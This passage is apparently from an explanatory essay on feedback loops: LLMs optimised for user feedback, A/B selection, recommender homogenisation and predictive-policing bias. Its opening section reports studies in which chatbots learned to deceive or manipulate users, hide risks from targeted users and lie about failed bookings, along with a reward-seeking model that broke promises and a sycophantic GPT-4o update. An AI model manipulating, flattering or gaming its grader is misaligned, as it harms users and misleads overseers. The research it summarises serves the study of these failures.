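Language models provide a newer test of whether training on users' reactions leads a system to influence those reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks and encourage users to try it, which raised its later ratings by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

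In another setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from details about their character and encouraged only them. Such targeting would be hard to detect in overall figures. If a system halved the residual variance of 2 percent of users, total residual variance would fall by only 1 percent. With independent normal data, detecting that fall with 80 percent power takes about 310,000 observations per period. If the monitor knew which users to examine, about 65 observations per period would be enough.

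Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Adding general safety data did little to reduce it, even when this made up 75 percent of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. But in a booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings and led it to talk users out of booking instead. Training over up to ten steps of conversation didn't produce significantly more harm than training over one or two, though the researchers attribute this to unstable training.

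The same kind of training has had milder side effects with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on the predicted chance that a user would respond with a heart emoji. In a live A/B test, the version that gave this prediction the most weight received 28 percent more hearts. People often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and too much of this training led the model to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", in effect moving the conversation to a point where approval was more likely.

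Large models are too complex for unit tests like those of 2020, but researchers can still test what a model pursues. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what its automated grader rewards, then compared how the copies behaved. One model they tested was a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. It broke a promise in order to finish a task 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version from the same run, the rates were 40 and 24 percent.

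The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it has learned about its grader, but it doesn't test for steering. A developer could adapt it by giving one copy of the model documents saying that its score depends on how predictable users become over several months, and giving the other documents saying that only today's forecasts count. If the copies then treated users differently, the model would be acting on the incentive.

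### Product teams as an outer loop

A company also runs a selection process when it repeatedly tests new versions on users and keeps the best one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a Meta model for social chat. Conversations with each version helped train later ones. After the public launch, Meta compared each new version with the existing one in a seven-day A/B test, and seven of the eight new versions increased engagement. The other version scored unusually well on Meta's model of users' preferences, but in the A/B test it reduced the depth of engagement by 2.9 percent.

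Live tests can also lead a company to keep a harmful version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company released an update to GPT-4o after users in an A/B test seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt it was slightly off. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

Neither company reports testing whether the versions it kept had made users easier to predict, so it is only an inference that product teams could select for steering, as population-based training did. The selection is probably much weaker, because these tests compare a few versions instead of hundreds of learners. Random assignment also gives some of the protection of context swapping. If the existing version has made users more regular over six months, both arms of the next test include those users,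 so the existing version gains no advantage over its replacement.

This protection disappears if a company judges versions by their quarterly results, or keeps each version with its own group of users for months and then chooses the better performer. Long experiments can reward versions for slowly changing their users if the company uses the results to choose what to release.

The company can check a forecaster for this by privately scoring each version on both versions' users. Suppose the mean squared errors are as follows.

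| | Version A's users | Version B's users |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 50 | 57 |
| Version B | 48 | 54 |

B forecasts both groups better, but A wins an ordinary comparison by 50 to 54 only because its users are easier to forecast. If the company assigned users at random and the groups are large, A probably made them so. Comparing both versions on each group can miss some steering, because people may move towards the forecasts they see, which gives each version an advantage on its own users. This check should be run alongside a direct comparison of outcome variance in the two groups.

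## Recommenders and the similarity of their users

Critics often say that recommenders make people more alike, and streaming services and shops have run experiments large enough to test this. The criticism combines three claims: that people increasingly choose the same things, that each person chooses from a narrower range, and that people's preferences become more similar. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and testing each one requires different data.

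### Same choices, narrow choices and changed tastes

Let W be the chance that two choices by the same person fall in the same category, and let B be the chance that choices by two different people do. If p_ik is the share of person i's choices that go to category k, then in a large population

W = average over people of Σ_k p_ik²

B = Σ_k (average over people of p_ik)²

W rises when individuals narrow their range, and B rises when people concentrate in the same categories. The difference W − B equals the variance of p_ik across people, summed over categories, so it is zero when everyone has the same habits.

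Suppose four equally large groups of listeners each play a single, different podcast, so W is 1 and B is 0.25. A recommender then persuades everyone to split their time equally between the same two podcasts, so W falls to 0.5 and B rises to 0.5. Each person now listens to more podcasts, but everyone listens to the same ones. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, use a similar example to explain why many studies find wider individual consumption alongside more concentrated total consumption. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox. An early explanation, in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, is that recommenders can push each person towards new products but often push everyone towards the same ones.

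W and B also measure how well a forecaster can do. Under the quadratic scoring rule, an honest forecaster who knows each person's shares scores W on average. One who knows only the population's shares, as with new users, scores B. Narrowing therefore makes regular users easier to forecast, while crowding makes new users easier to forecast. In the podcast example, the score for regular users halves and the score for new users doubles.

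A shop can estimate B from the total sales of each item, but it needs individual purchase histories to estimate W. To show that a recommender changed either number, it also needs a comparison with people who did not use the recommender.

Neither number measures what people want. Someone may watch more crime dramas because the home page is full of them, because they have discovered a series they had never heard of, or because they have come to like the genre. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to observe what people choose once the recommender no longer selects their options.

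### Retraining in a simulated community

Much of the later work builds on a simulation by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. At each step, ten new items arrived and each of 100 users chose one item they had not chosen before. Users picked the item with the highest value of

(place in the list)^(−0.8) × (value the user expects)

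so an item in tenth place had to look more than six times as valuable as the top item to win.

Four of the recommenders learned from past choices, ranking items by popularity, content, what a user's friends had chosen, or matrix factorisation, which infers a few hidden dimensions of taste from the data. Chaney and colleagues compared these with a random ranking and with an ideal ranking based on how much each user would really value each item.

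The researchers paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar and calculated the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have chosen divided by the number at least one has chosen. Two people with ten items each, five in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. The researchers then subtracted the same pair's score under the ideal recommender. Users with similar tastes will choose some of the same items even then, so only the excess suggests a problem.

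When the researchers trained each recommender once, after 50 steps, users briefly became slightly more similar than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step after the tenth, every recommender except the random ranking made users more similar than the ideal one did. Further retraining kept increasing similarity without a corresponding increase in value to users. The excess similarity also appeared among randomly paired users. It was largest for the popularity ranking and smallest for the content-based one.

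The comparison between single and repeated training may overstate the effect of feedback. A recommender trained once could only suggest items that existed when it was trained, so its list became stale and users had more reason to look elsewhere. Retraining added both new items and data shaped by earlier recommendations, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

Users who got less value than they would have from the ideal recommender also tended to be more similar to their nearest neighbour. This suggests that most of the loss may fall on people with unusual tastes. But the simulation held preferences fixed, so it shows only that users' behaviour can become more alike than their preferences justify.

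### Simulated shoppers and listeners

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) began with real purchase histories from 2,191 Amazon customers, covering 1,561 product categories. They used six months of data to set up the recommenders, then simulated two years of purchases, one day at a time. Each simulated customer bought as many items on a given day as the real customer had.

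For each purchase, the customer had a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, of picking from the recommender's list of 20 suggestions. Otherwise the customer chose from a set in which 40 percent of the items were generally popular, 40 percent came from their own past purchases and 20 percent were new to them. The researchers retrained the recommender every month on the resulting purchases.

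The effect on similarity depended on the algorithm. Under LightGCN, which learns from the network of customers and the items they have bought, the average Jaccard index was 110 percent higher at full adoption than at zero adoption. Under NeuMF, a neural-network version of matrix factorisation, it was 33 percent lower. At an adoption rate of 80 percent, similarity rose steadily over the two years under LightGCN and stayed flat under NeuMF. NeuMF was the most accurate of the seven recommenders in a test on real purchases, so greater accuracy did not require making customers more alike.

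At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories. Figures in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) suggest that such narrow recommendations are a general warning sign that users will become more similar. The researchers simulated eight recommenders with 1,021 Amazon customers, and under three of them the similarity between customers more than doubled from zero to full adoption. In tests on real data, those three had covered only 2, 4 and 7 percent of the items, while the other five had covered between 39 and 71 percent. A company could check coverage before launch.

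The 2026 study also simulated 366 users of Last.fm, a service that records what people listen to, with 9,254 artists to choose from. The users' similarity rose by at most 15 percent and fell slightly under one recommender. The largest rise again came from the recommender with the lowest coverage. The catalogue was so large and varied that users had few artists in common to begin with, and many of the changes came from people replaying what they already knew.

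The researchers measured each person's range with a Gini coefficient of how unevenly their choices were spread over the items they had chosen. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had spread their choices more evenly under every recommender. On Amazon the differences were small, and some recommenders made choices slightly less even at intermediate adoption rates. But when the researchers held the adoption rate fixed and followed users over time, choices became less even under all eight recommenders in both data sets. They conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory.

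That conclusion seems too strong. They report the decline at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, and recommendations cannot have narrowed the choices of simulated customers who never followed them. A more likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which mostly offers customers popular items and things they have bought before.

The measure can also produce a decline by itself if it uses all purchases to date, as its definition implies. Suppose someone buys coffee and one item from a category they have never tried every month. After one month they have bought two things once each, and the Gini coefficient is 0. After a year they have bought coffee 12 times and 12 other things once each, and the coefficient is 0.42, although their habits have not changed.

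The recommender's effect is the difference between adoption rates at the same date, and by that measure it usually widened individual choice or left it about the same. A monitor who followed only a platform's users over time could wrongly blame the recommender for habits that people would have formed anyway.

### Better recommendations on Netflix

The largest recent experiment found that improving a recommender made viewing less concentrated. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was before the experiment. The other received every improvement Netflix released during that period, such as changes to the model's structure and to the weight it gave different user actions. All the researchers worked for Netflix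 during the project.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures concentration as the sum of the squared shares of all titles. It equals the chance that two randomly chosen plays are of the same title, so it is close to B with titles as the categories, except that heavy viewers count for more. In the group with the improved system, the index was 5.7 percent lower for recommendations and 1.2 percent lower for plays. Viewing moved from the most popular 5 percent of titles towards the rest of the more popular half, and hardly changed for the less popular half.

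Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests a hit when it can't tell what someone would like best. Suppose 60 percent of viewers would most enjoy a hit, 30 percent a moderately popular title and 10 percent an obscure one. If the system recognises half of the middle group and recommends the hit to everyone else, 85 percent of viewers see the hit. The chance that two viewers get the same recommendation is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 percent. If a better system recognises two thirds of the middle group, the chance falls to 68 percent. Obscure titles gain little because they produce too little data and few viewers would like them best.

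The improved system also increased the number of different titles each person watched by 1.2 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for total plays. This is evidence against narrowing, although the titles each person watched could still have become more similar in kind. People finished more titles and gave more positive ratings, so the extra variety did not come from recommending things they disliked.

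The experiment cannot show whether having a recommender at all makes people more alike, because both groups had personalised recommendations. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used a statistical model of two million American subscribers to study that question. The model implies that recommending whatever is most popular would reduce engagement by 12 percent, and that returning to matrix factorisation, which Netflix used a decade earlier, would reduce it by 4 percent. Both changes would also make viewing much less varied. Recommending titles at random would reduce engagement by 16 percent and hardly increase variety.

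By this estimate, the current recommender barely reduces variety for viewers compared with a random home page. The researchers checked the model against a randomised experiment that changed how prominently Netflix showed different kinds of title. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. But the model was trained on data from viewers whose habits had formed while they were using Netflix's recommender, so it can't show what those habits would have been without one.

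### Earlier experiments at a retailer and on Spotify

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found the diversity paradox in a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer, with about 1.1 million users and 82,290 products. The recommenders used collaborative filtering, which suggests items that similar customers have bought or viewed. Overall sales became more concentrated than without recommendations, especially when the system learned from purchases instead of page views, but the range of products each customer bought stayed the same or widened.

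Holtz and colleagues found the opposite on Spotify in spring 2019. Their two-week experiment covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. One group saw ten podcasts that a neural network selected based on their music history. The other saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country.

Personalisation increased podcast streams by 29 percent. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average entropy of each listener's categories was 11.5 percent lower with personalised recommendations, while diversity across listeners was 6 percent higher. Individuals seemed to listen to a narrower range of categories but differ more from each other.

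The evidence for narrowing is weaker than the figure suggests, because the two groups of listeners were not equivalent. Holtz and colleagues found that the extra streams came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast, and they acknowledge that the entropy comparison is not causal. Someone who plays a single podcast with one category label has an entropy of zero. Suppose 100 people would listen without personalisation, with an average entropy of 0.5, and personalisation brings in 20 more with an average of 0.15. The average falls to 0.44, a drop of about 12 percent, although nobody's listening has narrowed.

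Spotify also chose both sets of recommendations before the experiment and did not update them, so the results measure people's response to a personalised list, not the effect of a feedback loop.

### Why the results disagree

Each of these studies compared a recommender with a different alternative.

| Setting | Alternative | Similarity between people | Range of each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial community, simulated | Ideal recommender | Higher with retraining | Not measured |
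| Amazon customers, 2025 simulation | Nobody follows the recommender | 33% lower to 110% higher | Wider |
| North American retailer | No recommendations | More concentrated sales | Same or wider |
| Spotify podcasts | Popular podcasts | Lower | Apparently narrower |
| Netflix | Earlier version of the recommender | Less concentrated viewing | More titles |

The Spotify and retail results can both be right, because how diverse personalised recommendations look depends on what they are compared with. Almost any personalised list will look diverse beside a list of popular podcasts, which gives many people the same suggestions, but it might look uniform beside what people would find for themselves.

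The simulations also assume how much influence a recommender has. Barlacchi and colleagues' adoption rate is the probability that a customer picks from the list instead of choosing independently. Estimating it from the share of consumption that starts with a recommendation, which is about 80 percent of viewing hours on Netflix, would overstate the recommender's influence, because people would have watched some of those titles anyway.

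Zielnicki and colleagues measured how much more likely people were to watch a title Netflix had recommended to them than an average viewer would be to watch it without a recommendation. They attribute 51 percent of the difference to the recipients' existing tastes, 7 percent to the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and 42 percent to its extra effect on the people Netflix targeted. A simulation with 80 percent adoption could therefore greatly exaggerate the recommender's influence.

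Field experiments may miss effects that build up slowly. If similarity grew at a steady rate for two years, a 60-day experiment would capture about a twelfth of the change. Interference between the arms can hide more of it. A simulation avoids this interference by running each adoption rate separately, with its own data.

Simulated recommenders may also be worse at matching people to items. Many use older algorithms and learn from only a few hundred or a few thousand people. If scarce data makes a recommender favor hits, as in the Netflix model, these simulations will tend to show more crowding than a large modern service would produce. NeuMF's results show that a small data set doesn't always lead to crowding, but NeuMF was also the most accurate recommender in its simulation, so its results are consistent with the idea that poor matching leads to crowding.

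Differences in measurement make the studies still harder to reconcile. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, reviewed 15 simulations of recommenders, online information and opinion, and found that researchers had written their own software for 12 of them. The studies of filter bubbles, in which people see only what resembles their past choices, each defined and measured them differently. Lucherini and colleagues built a shared simulation tool partly to make such results easier to compare.

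### Do preferences themselves change?

There is little direct evidence that recommenders change people's preferences. None of the experiments above removed recommendations and then recorded what people chose from a neutral selection.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the closest experiment, which ran on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told people to go to sleep, to discourage late-night viewing. It randomly assigned 10 percent of its users to receive the promotion, and the researchers analysed 100,000 people from each group. The promotion applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

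Use of the app during those hours rose by 14.75 percent, and total use by 2.18 percent. Eight weeks after the campaign, night-time use was still 3.6 percent higher. These are large effects for a change to at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical user's daily feed.

A lasting effect might seem to show that the campaign changed what people liked. Luo and colleagues instead attribute it mainly to the recommender, which had learned from people's reactions to the celebrities. To test this, they split viewing in each category into two parts:

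videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

Recommendations shifted for weeks, most strongly towards categories common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. People played a larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category, and the increase had no clear link to celebrities. The researchers think the system had also become better at choosing videos within each category.

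However, a general increase in users' willingness to watch could produce the same rise, and the researchers cannot fully exclude it. The time of day could also explain the change in recommendations, since the ranking takes it into account and people who stayed up later may have received a different mix for that reason alone. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations for games rose by 3.9 percent in relative terms, compared with 0.6 percent for celebrity entertainment itself.

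The experiment did not measure whether people had become more alike. It does show why ending one intervention while the recommender keeps running is a poor test of whether preferences changed. The recommender can continue the effect using recorded data on what people did, even if their preferences have not changed.

People's choices outside the recommended part of a service provide another clue. Holtz and colleagues found some evidence that personalised podcast suggestions also affected what people played from other parts of the Spotify app. They describe an earlier experiment by Claussen and colleagues in which personalisation narrowed people's choices even in the sections of a website that were not personalised. These effects could come from changed tastes, but someone who discovers a podcast on the home page may simply search for the next episode.

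Attitude surveys would be a more direct measure. Barlacchi and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes. This is evidence against rapid changes in political views, but only weak evidence about entertainment or about changes over several years.

Simulations in which preferences converge usually assume that recommendations can change those preferences. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, represented each simulated user by a set of weights on product categories. A category's weight rose when the user liked a recommended item from it and fell when they disliked one. Users were more likely to like items that matched their existing weights. With data from the review site Ciao, the variety of recommended categories fell over time and accuracy rose at every level of personalisation tested.

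The accuracy measure explains part of this pattern. A recommendation counts as accurate if its match with the user's current weights is above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. The Ciao data have 28 categories. A user equally interested in all of them has a match of only 0.19 with any item from a single category, so recommending such an item could not count as accurate. The same recommendation could count once the user's interests had narrowed enough, even if the recommender had learned nothing.

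Tang and colleagues also prove that users in their model become more alike. They call this inevitable, but their result on lasting convergence applies to pairs of users who already lean strongly enough towards the category with the most items. The proof also assumes that tastes follow the model's rules, which only evidence from real people can test.

### An experiment for all three claims

A company could test all three claims by randomly assigning new users to its usual recommender or to a plain version of the service with search and a randomly ordered home page. Each group should have its own training data, and the experiment should last long enough for many rounds of retraining. If the company would otherwise show a list of popular items, it should add a third group that sees one, because the result may depend on what the recommender is compared with.

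Each month, the company would calculate W and B from the same number of choices per person, such as the first 20. For someone with n choices, of which n_k fall in category k, an unbiased estimate of W is

Σ_k n_k(n_k − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If the company used the squared shares instead, anyone who made only one choice would score 1, and a recommender that attracted occasional users would seem to narrow people's range. The company should also report how many people in each group made too few choices to include. If these numbers differ much between the groups, the company has the same problem as the Spotify experiment and cannot treat the difference in W as an effect on individuals.

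A higher W in the recommender group would indicate that individuals had narrowed their range, and a higher B would indicate that people had converged on the same categories. If W varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a difference of 0.01 with 80 percent power requires about 6,300 people per group. The company should calculate the uncertainty in B by resampling people rather than individual choices.

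To test for changed preferences, the company would then switch a random half of the recommender group to the plain version for two months and compare them with the people who had used the plain version all along. Both groups would see the same titles with the same descriptions, and nothing they did would affect what they saw next.

If the groups behave alike as soon as the recommender is off, the earlier difference came from what was on the screen. If former recommender users still choose differently from the other group among familiar titles, they may only be following habits or returning to things they discovered. Titles that arrive after the switch are more informative, because no recommender has promoted them to either group. If the groups kept choosing different kinds of new title, that would be evidence that preferences had changed. Preferences would have converged only if the former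 recommender users also chose more like one another, giving them a higher B for these titles than the other group.

That part of the experiment does not have to be very large. Suppose each person chooses one new title from ten genres, and one genre gets a fifth of the choices while the others share the rest equally. B is then 0.11, and detecting a 5 percent increase in it with 80 percent power takes about 4,000 people per group. But with only one choice per person, the company cannot distinguish a population with identical mixed tastes from one divided into separate camps. It needs at least two choices from each person to estimate W for the new titles as well and check whether W − B has fallen.

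## Predictive policing and the records it creates

A police force learns about only some of the crimes in its area, and which ones it learns about depends partly on where it sends officers. Residents report some incidents, and officers discover others on patrol. Place-based predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime is most likely during the next shift, and officers patrol those places. The incidents they discover are added to the records the software uses for its next forecast.

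This loop can concentrate the records in a few places even if crime doesn't change. Suppose 100 drug deals happen every month in each of two districts and residents report none of them. If officers spend 90 percent of their patrol time in one district and record deals at the same hourly rate in both, about 90 percent of the recorded deals will come from that district. The police have few records from the places they seldom visit, just as the bank sees repayments only from the applicants it accepted.

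The strength of the loop depends on the offence. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses report around 80 percent of the crimes that reach the police, and officers at the scene report about 6 percent. Burglary victims often call the police, but drug deals and concealed knives usually enter the records only because an officer found them.

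### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model the loop as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day works as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the district of that colour.
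2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers an incident, add another ball of the same colour.

Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of balls, and λ_A and λ_B the chances that a visit to each district leads to a discovery. The chance of adding a ball on a given day is then

for A: λ_A × n_A / (n_A + n_B)

for B: λ_B × n_B / (n_A + n_B)

A district's new records therefore depend on its old records as well as its crime. Suppose a visit leads to a discovery 40 percent of the time in A and 50 percent in B, and the urn starts with two balls of each colour. The first five days might go like this:

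| Day | Chance of a visit to B | District visited | Incident found | Balls afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | B | Yes | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 60% | B | No | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 60% | A | Yes | 3, 3 |
| 4 | 50% | B | Yes | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 57% | B | Yes | 3, 5 |

B now has 62.5 percent of the records. If the force divided its patrols in proportion to crime, B would get 55.6 percent of them. B's share of the urn keeps rising toward 100 percent instead of settling at that figure, because B gets more visits and each visit is more likely to lead to a discovery. With 55.6 percent of the visits, B supplies 61 percent of the new records, and with 61 percent of the visits it supplies 66 percent.

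Ensign and colleagues prove that the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference in crime rates (10 and 11 percent in their example). If the rates are equal, the split of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting records and early luck. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of the two districts ends up with more than 90 percent of the patrols.

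A forecast of which district the next recorded incident will come from has a mean squared error of about 0.25 when the records are evenly split between districts A and B, and almost zero when nearly all of them come from B. In the 10 and 11 percent example, the forecasts would become almost perfect even though A still had 48 percent of the crime.

Reaching the long-run outcome can take an extremely long time, however. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and the rates are 10 and 11 percent, a rough calculation that ignores luck gives about 350 billion discoveries before B gets 90 percent of the patrols. Real systems move faster because they discard old records. Ensign and colleagues model this by removing each ball with a probability of 1 percent per day, which cuts the time to about six years. But the urn then holds only about ten balls, so luck matters a great deal. Another rough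 calculation suggests that the district with less crime ends up with all the patrols nearly 40 percent of the time.

More frequent discoveries make the result less random. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues modeled two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the area with more crime, although dividing them in proportion to crime would have sent only 56.7 percent there.

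Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both reflect true crime, the busier Oakland area gets about 60 percent of patrols under the paper's formula. In the 10 and 11 percent example, B gets 53.6 percent instead of its proportional share of 52.4 percent. If discoveries have a weight of only 6 percent, B gets 52.5 percent. So this loop alone can't explain a large concentration of patrols for crimes that residents usually report.

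### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by filtering the records. After each discovery, they draw a second ball and add the new one only if the second ball has the other colour. The more often officers visit a district, the less likely each discovery there is to be added to the records. The table shows the effect when nine tenths of the balls are red and both true rates are 10 percent.

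| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a visit | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a visit that finds an incident | 9% | 1% |
| Chance of keeping the record | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of adding a ball | 0.9% | 0.9% |

In general, if s_A and s_B are the two districts' shares of the balls, the chances of adding a ball are λ_A × s_A × s_B for A and λ_B × s_B × s_A for B. The shares cancel out of the ratio, so new balls arrive in proportion to λ_A and λ_B regardless of where patrols have gone. The urn's contents gradually approach the same proportions.

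The filter discards 82 percent of the discoveries in this example. A police force could instead keep them all and weight each by 1 divided by the probability of a patrol there, as hospitals can weight untreated patients by their chance of going untreated. Discoveries in rarely patrolled places would then have large weights, which would make the estimates noisy. If the data include residents' reports, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discoveries. They give full weight to reports from the district the officer didn't visit, to make up for the discoveries missing there.

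They also tested the filter on the published algorithm of PredPol, an American company later called Geolitica. Without the filter, the share of patrols sent to each area varied wildly between simulated years. Adding it made the share fluctuate around the right level, though the results were still noisy.

The correction works only if every place has some chance of being patrolled. Software that sends officers only to the 20 highest-ranked places gives all the others a chance of zero, and no weight can recover incidents that nobody was there to discover. The correction also assumes that officers find the same share of crime wherever they go. If they search more people in one district, it will count the extra discoveries as extra crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail when the records don't track true crime rates.

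*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) describes another algorithm, which learns crime rates while accounting for officers seeing only some of the crime. On Philadelphia data, it quickly found the best allocation of officers under a fairness constraint. But the test treated crimes reported to the police as the true amount of crime, so it couldn't reveal any bias in the reports.

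### Drug arrests in Oakland

The Oakland data came from an earlier simulation in Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They combined a synthetic population of the city with a national health survey to estimate where people used illegal drugs. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

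Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. In the version that Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe, the forecast rate of crime in square n at time t is

λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

where μ_n is the square's long-term rate and the sum runs over its past incidents, at times t_i. Each incident temporarily raises the forecast. On average it triggers θ further incidents, and its effect fades at the rate ω. Only recorded incidents enter the formula, so an extra arrest raises the forecast whether or not there was any extra crime.

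The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were similar. This disparity would arise even without feedback, because the arrest records were already uneven. Lum and Isaac describe such software as "predicting future policing, not future crime".

To study feedback, they assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime in targeted squares and added those incidents to the data. The gap between forecasts for targeted and other squares widened. But a fixed 20 percent increase creates much weaker feedback than the urn model, where a district without patrols produces no records. Once the inflated records fill the training window, forecasts for the targeted squares should level off at about 20 percent above what they would otherwise have been.

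PredPol objected that it did not use drug offences or arrests in its forecasts. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), a reply to critics, argues that even representative data would become unrepresentative if officers found additional crime in targeted places. The argument is right about the mechanism, but the size of the effect in practice depends on how many of the software's input records come from officers' discoveries, and the simulation assumed that number.

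### Bias in victims' reports

Using only victims' reports would break the link between patrols and discoveries, but victims don't report crime at the same rate everywhere. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, 2021) simulated the consequences using a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Depending on the district, 5 to 18 percent of people had been victims of crime in the previous six months, and 13 to 33 percent of those victims had reported it.

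In the district of Usaquén, 18 percent of residents were victims of crime and 13 percent of those victims reported it, or 2.3 reports per hundred residents. In Kennedy, 13 percent were victims but 28 percent of them reported it, or 3.6 reports per hundred. The police would therefore see about 50 percent more crime per resident in Kennedy, although a larger share of residents were victims in Usaquén.

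Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime, trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes, and used it to choose 50 one-kilometre squares each day. The model selected 20.4 percent as many squares in Usaquén as a ranking by true crime would have, and 126.1 percent as many in Kennedy. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model selected it. A simple moving average gave similar results, so the bias came from the data rather than an unusual feature of the model.

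Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of selected squares close to the right level in many districts. But the corrected forecasts often selected the wrong squares, because the correction scaled every forecast in a district by the same factor. Correcting individual squares would require surveying hundreds of small areas separately.

This simulation has no patrols, so the bias it shows exists from the first forecast, without a feedback loop. Patrols could add a loop by changing people's willingness to report. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research in which people who saw the police as legitimate were more willing to report crime. Heavy patrols that damage trust could therefore reduce reports and make a district look safer. A district's ethnic make-up is not a reliable guide to whether reporting will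 rise or fall. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing.

### Software compared with older methods

Police forces used maps of past crime long before they had predictive software, and those maps can create the same loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with two simple density maps in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore. One map used a month of records and the other at least a year. Each officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood, and in four of the eight scenarios residents also reported 40 percent of crimes.

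Patrols became more concentrated over time under both kinds of method. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios and spread officers most evenly between neighbourhoods in six. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. But the gap in average police share between Black and White neighbourhoods, one measure of racial bias, changed fastest under the one-month map in five of the eight scenarios. In some scenarios the bias was towards heavier policing of White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

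Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's police records as a complete record of crime, assumed the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood and left out deterrence. Their comparison shows how the methods respond to identical records, but it can't establish which would be fairer to residents of the real city.

People, like the software, can mistake more reports for more crime. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary results from a study in which 182 Colombian police captains saw the number of reports and the reporting rate in two fictitious neighbourhoods and guessed which had more crime. They were right 77 percent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41 percent when they had to adjust for the reporting rates. An algorithm that made the adjustment did not improve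 the average result, because the captains who most needed it overrode it. A force that corrects its software may therefore also need to check whether officers follow the corrected forecasts.

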